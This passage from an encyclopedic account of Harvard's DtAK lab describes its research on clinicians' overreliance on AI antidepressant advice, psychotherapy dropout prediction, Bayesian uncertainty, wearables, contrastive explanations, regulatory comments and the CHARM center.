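- no explanation at all
- a placebo, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes
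- four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction
- prescribing rules from experts, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia

The clinicians scored 0.357 on average without recommendations and 0.356 with them, far below the 0.667 that the simulated system would have scored alone.

The average hides a difference between good and bad advice. Correct recommendations raised the score to 0.384, which was not a significant improvement, while incorrect ones lowered it to 0.299, which was a significant drop. The scores for each kind of explanation were as follows:

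| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Incorrect recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

With correct recommendations, the kind of explanation made no significant difference. With incorrect ones, only the feature-based explanation led to a score significantly below the baseline. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that this explanation contained too little information and was easy to accept. They conclude that explanations are not enough to stop people from following an AI's advice when it is wrong, and can make this overreliance worse. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because the fair comparison is between incorrect advice with the feature-based explanation and incorrect advice with no explanation, and the confidence intervals for those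 two scores overlap considerably.

The clinicians seemed not to notice the effect on their choices. Their confidence stayed at about 3.6 or 3.7 out of 5 in every condition. They rated correct recommendations as slightly more helpful than incorrect ones (3.52 versus 3.40), but the kind of explanation did not affect these ratings. Doctors' opinions of a tool are therefore a poor guide to whether it helps them.

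Overreliance was one problem, but many clinicians also ignored good advice. Those with no knowledge of machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. The more familiar group tended to rate the recommendations as more useful, but they followed them less and tended to choose worse drugs.

This experiment was one of the lab's closest approaches to the test with real users that Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for in 2017, although the patients were imaginary. All the experts who set the correct answers came from the northeastern United States, and the experiment left out drug combinations and psychotherapy.

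Doshi-Velez's later remarks fit these results, though she did not attribute her change of mind to this one experiment. She told The Harvard Crimson that much of the early effort went into asking "Which treatment for which patient?" She later came to prefer showing the expected pros and cons of three or five options. Choosing between options puts a doctor in a different frame of mind from receiving a single instruction, which the doctor may follow because the AI seems authoritative, or because disobeying it could mean having to explain a bad outcome to an employer.

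The lab built a prototype along these lines that fills in a patient's conditions from the health record and lets the doctor switch each one on or off. If a patient sleeps badly but has no diagnosis of insomnia, the doctor can add insomnia and avoid drugs that disturb sleep.

The antidepressant experiment also gives reason for caution about this approach. Participants saw a list of five drugs, each with predicted chances that the patient would stay on it or drop out, and a bad first suggestion still misled them. Any benefit would therefore have to come from the pros and cons or from the interaction.

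### Psychotherapy dropout and twisted arteries

More recent work on depression has looked at clinicians' behavior as well as patients'. Sarah Rathnam, a PhD student in the lab, led a study in *JAMA Psychiatry* that used records from two large academic medical centers and six community hospitals. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *Clinician Level Differences Significantly Affect MDD Prescribing Outcomes*, prescribing patterns and patients' outcomes varied significantly between groups of prescribers. Like the work on decision points in intensive care, the study examined disagreement among doctors.

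In 2026, Benjamin Giber, Abhishek Sharma, Perlis, McCoy, Doshi-Velez and others published a study of psychotherapy dropout in *JAMA Network Open*. It covered 40,732 people with depression, aged 18 to 80, who had attended at least one individual session. García (2026) reports in *La mayoría de los abandonos de la psicoterapia se produce en las primeras sesiones*, an article for the Spanish psychology site Infocop, that dropout meant attending one to three sessions within a month and not returning in the next five months. By this definition, 11,571 people, or 28.4 percent, dropped out, most of them after the first session.

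The study's preprint, *Predictors of dropout from psychotherapy in community settings*, describes how well two models predicted dropout using health records collected in Massachusetts between 2008 and 2022. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who dropped out than to one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Logistic regression, a simple standard method, reached 0.64, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.66.

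These models would often be wrong about individuals, so the factors they link to dropout may be more useful than their predictions. People who had already had contact with mental health services, such as a psychiatric evaluation, were less likely to drop out, while those with a previous medical admission were more likely to. The preprint suggests that brief psychological help within medical settings might keep more people in treatment, but the records can't show whether it would. The researchers included only people with another documented visit in the years before and after the session, so the results may not apply to those who rarely see a doctor.

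White and non-Hispanic patients were also less likely to drop out. A hospital could use this finding to offer other patients more support, or a therapist with a long waiting list could use it to pass over those patients, and the model would be equally accurate in both cases.

The lab's work on heart disease concerns measurement more than treatment choice. CHARM, a Harvard center that Doshi-Velez helps lead, lists a 2026 paper in *JACC Advances* on using machine learning to quantify coronary artery tortuosity, or how much the heart's arteries twist. José Roberto Tello Ayala was its first author, and the cardiologist Akl Fahed and Doshi-Velez were co-authors.

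### From research to hospital use

The intensive-care and depression results above come from past records, simulations or hypothetical patients. They show what the lab's methods might do in a hospital, but none measures whether patients' health changed after doctors started using a tool. Sharma and colleagues mention one intermediate step, a silent trial, in which a system would run alongside normal care to show where it and the doctors disagree before anyone acts on its advice.

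Jacobs and colleagues wrote in 2021 that machine learning had not yet meaningfully influenced real-world care. According to the 2026 systematic review *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, doctors still choose antidepressants mainly by trial and error, and only about 42 to 53 percent of patients respond.

Doshi-Velez attributes much of the difficulty to how hospitals work. She told The Harvard Crimson that staff have to monitor an AI system constantly and keep adjusting it to new data, unlike a device that a hospital buys once, and that "hospitals are not designed for this type of object". Hospitals are also businesses that risk fines and damage to their reputation if they break rules, and in her view American regulation and payment systems make it hard to experiment safely.

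The need for adjustment follows from an argument by Joseph Futoma, Celi, Doshi-Velez and others, who called generalizability a "myth" in a 2020 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*. If a model has to fit the place where doctors use it, a hospital can't rely only on a test done elsewhere. Each hospital needs people who can check the model against its own patients, and small hospitals are the least likely to have them.

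This account is plausible, but the lab's findings suggest that hospitals also have reasons to hesitate that better administration would not fix. A dropout model with an AUC of 0.66 would raise many false alarms, and the clinicians in the antidepressant experiment gained nothing from a system that was right two-thirds of the time.

By 2024, Doshi-Velez was still analyzing hospital records but had also begun moving the lab toward wearable devices, partly because such devices can reach people without going through a hospital.

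## Growth, alumni and the move to human–AI decision-making, 2018–2026

The lab had grown by the time it turned to wearables. Doshi-Velez's CV shows two PhD students at the end of 2016, six in 2018 and eight in early 2021. For 2015 to 2021, it lists 40 undergraduates, 10 master's students, 10 PhD students and 8 postdocs or long-term visitors. Thirteen of the undergraduates started in 2019. Andrew Ross and Weiwei Pan each appear twice because they stayed on after their master's degrees.

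The list omits some people who took part in the lab's work, including Beau Coker and Shalmali Joshi. Both published with the group, and Doshi-Velez (2021) credited them alongside the lab's students in *Response to Request for Information and Comment*, a submission to US financial regulators.

In 2019 Doshi-Velez became an associate professor and won two Harvard awards for mentoring. Harvard's president, Lawrence Bacow, approved her promotion to tenured full professor, effective July 2021. Harvard SEAS's *Finale Doshi-Velez granted tenure* still describes her work as applying machine learning to health care, including treatments for diseases "ranging from HIV to depression".

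The lab's size in late 2026 is harder to establish. CHARM's *People* page lists 23 PhD students from several research groups without sorting them by group. Papers and the curriculum vitae connect at least four of them to DtAK. Leo Benac worked on the decision-point algorithm, José Roberto Tello Ayala on twisted arteries, and Hiwot Belay Tadesse on explanations. Esther Brown joined as a master's student in 2021. Because this count is a minimum, it does not show that the lab has shrunk.

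Doshi-Velez has become more selective about new members. In *Joining*, she says she is open to PhD students whose interests match hers exceptionally well, and that she does not take master's students directly. Postdocs mentor two or three students each. She does not work on robots, although her doctorate began in robotics. She is expanding into human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how design affects what they do.

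### Weiwei Pan

Before moving to machine learning, Pan was a mathematician working in algebraic topology, which uses algebra to distinguish shapes that cannot be stretched or bent into one another. Pan completed a doctorate in 2009 and was an assistant professor at Saint Mary's College of California until 2015, with a postdoctoral stay in Germany from 2011 to 2013. Pan returned to master's-level study from 2015 to 2017, then became a postdoc at Harvard.

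By 2025, Pan was both a researcher in the lab and Harvard's Assistant Director for Graduate Studies in Data Science. The assistant director advises master's students, helps with admissions and teaches, according to Harvard University's May 2026 job advertisement, *Assistant Director for Graduate Studies in Data Science*. Pan may therefore have left the post, though Harvard could also have been hiring a second person.

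Much of Pan's research concerns uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks. An ordinary neural network has one value for each of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A Bayesian one has a probability distribution over the weights, so it can make many predictions for the same patient. The more these predictions differ, the greater the model's uncertainty. If they differ widely, the model probably has little relevant data, and a doctor should be wary.

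Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a network of useful size, so researchers approximate it, often with the kind of variational inference that Doshi-Velez had used for the Indian Buffet Process. A common version treats every weight as independent of the others. In a paper on DtAK's publication list, Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez found that very wide networks with this approximation can make predictions that don't depend on the training data. Such a network's prediction for a patient who resembles thousands in the records would be as uncertain as it was before training. The approximation causes this problem, since exact Bayesian inference would use the data.

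Pan also worked with Doshi-Velez and Yaniv Yacoby, a PhD student from 2018, on networks with a hidden input. These predict an outcome as

y = f(x, z; W) + noise

where x is what the hospital recorded about a patient, W is the weights, and z stands for whatever nobody recorded. The hidden input lets the model represent two patients who look identical on paper but respond differently. It also creates an ambiguity. Suppose the true rule is y = x. A model could instead learn y = z and set each training patient's z equal to that patient's x. It would fit the training data perfectly but be useless for a new patient, whose z is unknown. As a master's student, Pan had studied a similar ambiguity in the matrix factorizations that Arjumand Masood worked on.

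### Where members went

Doshi-Velez lists nine former PhD students, postdocs and visitors who had moved on to jobs by 2021. Five went to universities or research institutes and four to companies.

| Member | Role in the lab | First destination |
|---|---|---|
| Arjumand Masood | PhD student, 2015–2019 | Boston Consulting Group |
| Omer Gottesman | PhD student, 2016–2020 | Postdoc, Brown University |
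| Andrew Ross | Master's and PhD student, 2016–2021 | Postdoc, Columbia University |
| Michael Hughes | Postdoc, 2016–2018 | Assistant professor, Tufts University |
| Juan Quiroz | Postdoc or visitor, 2017 | Research fellow, Australian Institute of Health Innovation |
| Mahdi Pakdaman | Postdoc or visitor, 2017–2018 | Applied scientist, Microsoft |
| Melanie Pradier | Postdoc, 2017–2020 | Microsoft Research, Cambridge, UK |
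| Joseph Futoma | Postdoc, 2018–2020 | Mobile health research, Apple |
| Sonali Parbhoo | Postdoc, 2019–2021 | Faculty, Imperial College London |

These are first jobs, and some of the nine have probably moved since. Eura Nofshin, a later graduate listed in the curriculum vitae as Eura Shin, was a postdoc at Brown in late 2026. Gottesman had earlier gone to Brown to work with Michael Littman and with George Konidaris, who has long collaborated with Doshi-Velez on hidden-parameter models.

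Several members kept publishing with the lab after their first years there. CHARM's list of publications includes a 2026 paper by Benac, Abhishek Sharma, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez on using demonstrations to learn how a system changes in response to actions. Yacoby and Pan wrote a 2025 paper with Tadesse, Doshi-Velez and Alihan Hüyük on trade-offs between properties of explanations. Isaac Lage also contributed to the 2021 submission to regulators.

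By 2021, 15 undergraduates had published with Doshi-Velez. Angela Fan, who wrote a thesis in 2016, worked with her and the statistician Luke Miratrix on judging and improving the themes that topic models find. Wanqian Yang and Jason Ma won Harvard's Hoopes Prize for their theses. Yang was also first author of a paper on Bayesian neural networks that obey limits set by experts. The NeurIPS conference placed the paper among its top 3 percent in 2020.

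Victoria Krakovna, who went on to AI safety research, is probably best described as a collaborator rather than an alumna, because Doshi-Velez does not list Krakovna among the students she supervised. In 2016 the two wrote a workshop paper on making recurrent neural networks more interpretable, and both contributed to a paper on how a program could learn grammar from speech addressed to children.

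### A broader mission

In July 2021, the lab described itself as using probabilistic machine learning for decisions, "with a focus on healthcare applications". By December 2025, DtAK referred to decisions "involving humans and AI", and had replaced healthcare with "health and wellness" and added AI accountability and regulation. The technical questions below this introduction were the same as in 2021, so the lab had changed its stated scope more than its methods.

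By July 2026, the lab's questions had also changed. Doshi-Velez now asks how AI can help people "be who they want to be" as well as do what they need to do. The lab lists decision-making first among its three areas, up from second, and probabilistic modeling last, down from first. It now groups interpretability with interaction instead of statistical validation. It describes off-policy evaluation, the subject of much of its hospital work, as something it has "had significant efforts around".

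In the new statement, the lab also distinguishes a narrow task from the larger aim it serves. An AI system might help a patient choose a drug, but the patient's larger aim is to become healthier and keep some control over how. A better drug may not achieve this if the patient stops taking it. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted explanations to reveal when a system had left out such an aim, while the lab now wants to include it in the design.

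One project aims to let users give a system information it was not designed to take. Most statistical models accept only the kinds of input they were trained on, so they cannot account for a drug allergy if allergies were not included. Large language models accept any remark but do not necessarily give it the right weight. In DtAK's *Profile of the Data to Actionable Knowledge Lab at Harvard*, the lab proposes to combine the flexibility of language models with the rigor of statistical models. Its prototype for depression lets doctors switch a patient's conditions on and off, but only conditions the designers have already listed.

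### Wearables and negotiation

Doshi-Velez told The Harvard Crimson in 2024 that the lab had a few donated Garmin watches and was working with the company Labfront, which handles much of the basic data management. Early experiments found that self-described introverts and extroverts had very different bodily signals during social interactions.

The technical problem is to find out what works for one person. Suppose a watch detects stress and its owner could take a walk or do a breathing exercise. Trying each several times would show which helps more, but every trial of the worse option leaves the owner stressed for longer. Doshi-Velez studied the same trade-off between gaining knowledge and gaining reward in her doctorate. Here, there is much less data than a hospital has. People also don't always follow advice. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2024 paper by Nofshin, Siddharth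 Swaroop, Pan, the statistician Susan Murphy and Doshi-Velez on using reinforcement learning to help people whose own planning is imperfect.

In a 2026 paper in *npj Biosensing*, Ali Kargarandehkordi, Tadesse, Doshi-Velez and others reported that data from consumer wearables were of limited use for predicting substance use and craving, even when the models were adapted to each person.

Humanitarian negotiation has a similar structure to the wristwatch example. A negotiator makes a series of decisions with incomplete information about the other side, and a good summary of the case is only one step toward an agreement. Benac now lists negotiation as a research interest. Learning a policy from records is harder in this field because crises don't provide thousands of comparable decisions. The lab's older question of how to provide useful information without a learned policy therefore becomes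 more important.

### Can AI advice make people better at deciding?

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested whether people made better decisions on their own after the AI was gone. Measuring only the decisions people make while using AI is not enough to show whether it helps them in the longer term. Doshi-Velez and Krzysztof Gajos were co-authors, and the team presented the study at the CHI conference in 2025.

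Most explanations, which Buçinca and colleagues call unilateral, list the reasons for the AI's choice. A contrastive explanation instead shows why the AI chose one option over another that the person probably had in mind, so someone who already knows most of the reasons can concentrate on the one they missed.

The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. Many people would choose resistance training for her, while the AI suggests Pilates.

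To produce the explanations, the researchers scored each exercise for each person on intensity, goals and preferences, then multiplied each score by a weight for its importance. They learned one set of weights from an exercise scientist's rankings to identify the best exercise, and another from the choices of ordinary people online to predict the likely mistake. The system then subtracts the weighted scores of the mistake from those of the AI's choice, using the expert's weights for both.

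In a made-up example, Pilates scores 1 for muscle and 3 for flexibility, resistance training scores 2 and 0, and the two score equally on everything else. The differences for Pilates are therefore −1 for muscle and +3 for flexibility. The explanation includes resistance training's advantage for muscle and Pilates' much larger advantage for flexibility, and leaves out the rest. GPT-4 wrote the text, but it did not choose the exercises or the points of difference, which left it less room to invent things.

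The researchers recruited 800 US adults and kept 628 for the analysis. Each participant answered 5 questions alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and 5 more alone. The simulated AI was right on 10 of the 14 questions (71.4 percent), while people without help were right about 30 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the most common wrong answer, so its errors looked reasonable.

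The scores on the last five questions, adjusted for the first five, were as follows:

| Help with the middle 14 questions | Share correct afterward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Unilateral explanation | 0.39 |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 0.41 |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 0.43 |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 0.47 |

Contrasting the AI's choice with the predicted mistake led to significantly more learning than the unilateral explanation (p = 0.02), without making the assisted decisions less accurate. The gain was modest, about 0.4 more correct answers out of five. Unilateral explanations were not significantly better than no help.

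The reason for the gain is less clear. Participants scored slightly, but not significantly, lower when the AI's answer was contrasted with their own choice than when it was contrasted with a predicted one. If the gain came from addressing a person's actual mistake, using their own choice should have worked at least as well. One possible reason it didn't is that participants in that group saw a unilateral explanation whenever they had agreed with the AI, so they saw fewer contrasts. Contrasting the answer with a predicted mistake also beat contrasting it with a random exercise by only a marginally significant amount, so some of the benefit may come from comparing any two options.

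The comparison with the group that had no AI is weaker than it looks because the researchers filtered only the other four groups, removing people who scored below 20 percent or chose the same exercise more than half the time. This probably lowered the no-AI group's average relative to the others. The problem does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation. However, the final test came right after the practice, so it did not measure whether the learning lasted, and the participants were not professionals with years of habits to change.

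Participants felt more competent and more in control when they saw the contrast before deciding than when the AI commented on a choice they had already made. This matters because making people decide first is a known way to reduce overreliance, but people tend to dislike it. Swaroop, Buçinca, Gajos and Doshi-Velez addressed that problem in another 2025 paper by adapting the assistance to how much each person overrelies on AI. A system could then reserve the more demanding kinds of help for those who need them. Help that makes people think can also slow them down, a related problem that their 2024 paper addressed for decisions under time pressure.

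### Advice to regulators

The lab's interest in who needs an explanation, and for what, also shaped its advice to the US government. In July 2021, five financial agencies were asking for comments on banks' use of AI, and had defined explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. Doshi-Velez and the lab proposed defining an explanation by its purpose instead, as information that lets users "make the decision they are trying to make". Under this definition, a regulator deciding whether to allow a lending model and a customer disputing a loan refusal would need different explanations of the same system.

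Like Doshi-Velez and Kim in 2017, the lab called for explanations selectively, arguing that they matter most where no simple, reliable measure of success exists. For high-stakes decisions, the lab recommended starting with a model simple enough for people to inspect completely. It also proposed a public database of anonymized financial records, like the MIMIC database for intensive care, so that outside researchers could look for discrimination.

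One of its proposals was a "check engine" light for AI, a warning that a model may need inspection before it fails unnoticed. The comparison works well for some faults, such as a sudden change in the kinds of customers applying for loans, but less well for fairness, where the lab's submission describes appropriate behavior as "more subtle and contextual". Engineers can specify in advance when a car's light should come on, but somebody would still have to decide what should trigger a warning about fairness.

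In 2024, Doshi-Velez told The Harvard Crimson that the main gap in regulation was still that rules require AI to be fair and its data to be representative, but provide no way to measure either. She was especially concerned about "boring AI" used to make decisions about credit, housing benefits or suspected fraud, which can shut out marginalized groups without attracting much attention. She and Harvard computer scientist Elena Glassman also submitted a comment on AI to the National Institute of Standards and Technology with help from Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, according to the Berkman Klein Center.

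In 2026, as part of the lab's health research, Anna Trella, Murphy, Doshi-Velez and others published a paper on how to monitor algorithms that keep learning while they send people health advice. Such an algorithm can go wrong after testing ends, so an early warning is more useful than a single approval.

### CHARM

Doshi-Velez, Gajos, Glassman and the visualization researcher Hanspeter Pfister lead the Center for Human-Driven AI Research and Methods (CHARM), which is part of SEAS. Murphy is an affiliate. The center was holding events by April 2026, when the computer scientist Barbara Grosz visited to discuss AI and society.

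CHARM brought together people who had worked with one another for years. Gajos had helped run the antidepressant experiment, Glassman had studied interpretability with Ross and Doshi-Velez, and Murphy co-advised Sarah Rathnam. DtAK remains a separate group within the center and contributes expertise in reinforcement learning and probability. The others bring more experience in designing and testing what users see.

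CHARM says it wants AI that "grows people, not replaces them". Its researchers ask whether a tool completed a task and also whether the person "left stronger" after using it. One way to test this is to assess people without the tool before and after they use it, as in the exercise experiment. A patient's health or a negotiator's judgment would take much longer to test, and people would be learning from many other things in the meantime.

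The center also wants to work with outside institutions to turn prototypes into products, and it invites companies to become partners. A company may prefer a tool that customers depend on over one that teaches them to manage without it, so partners' interests will not always match CHARM's aims.
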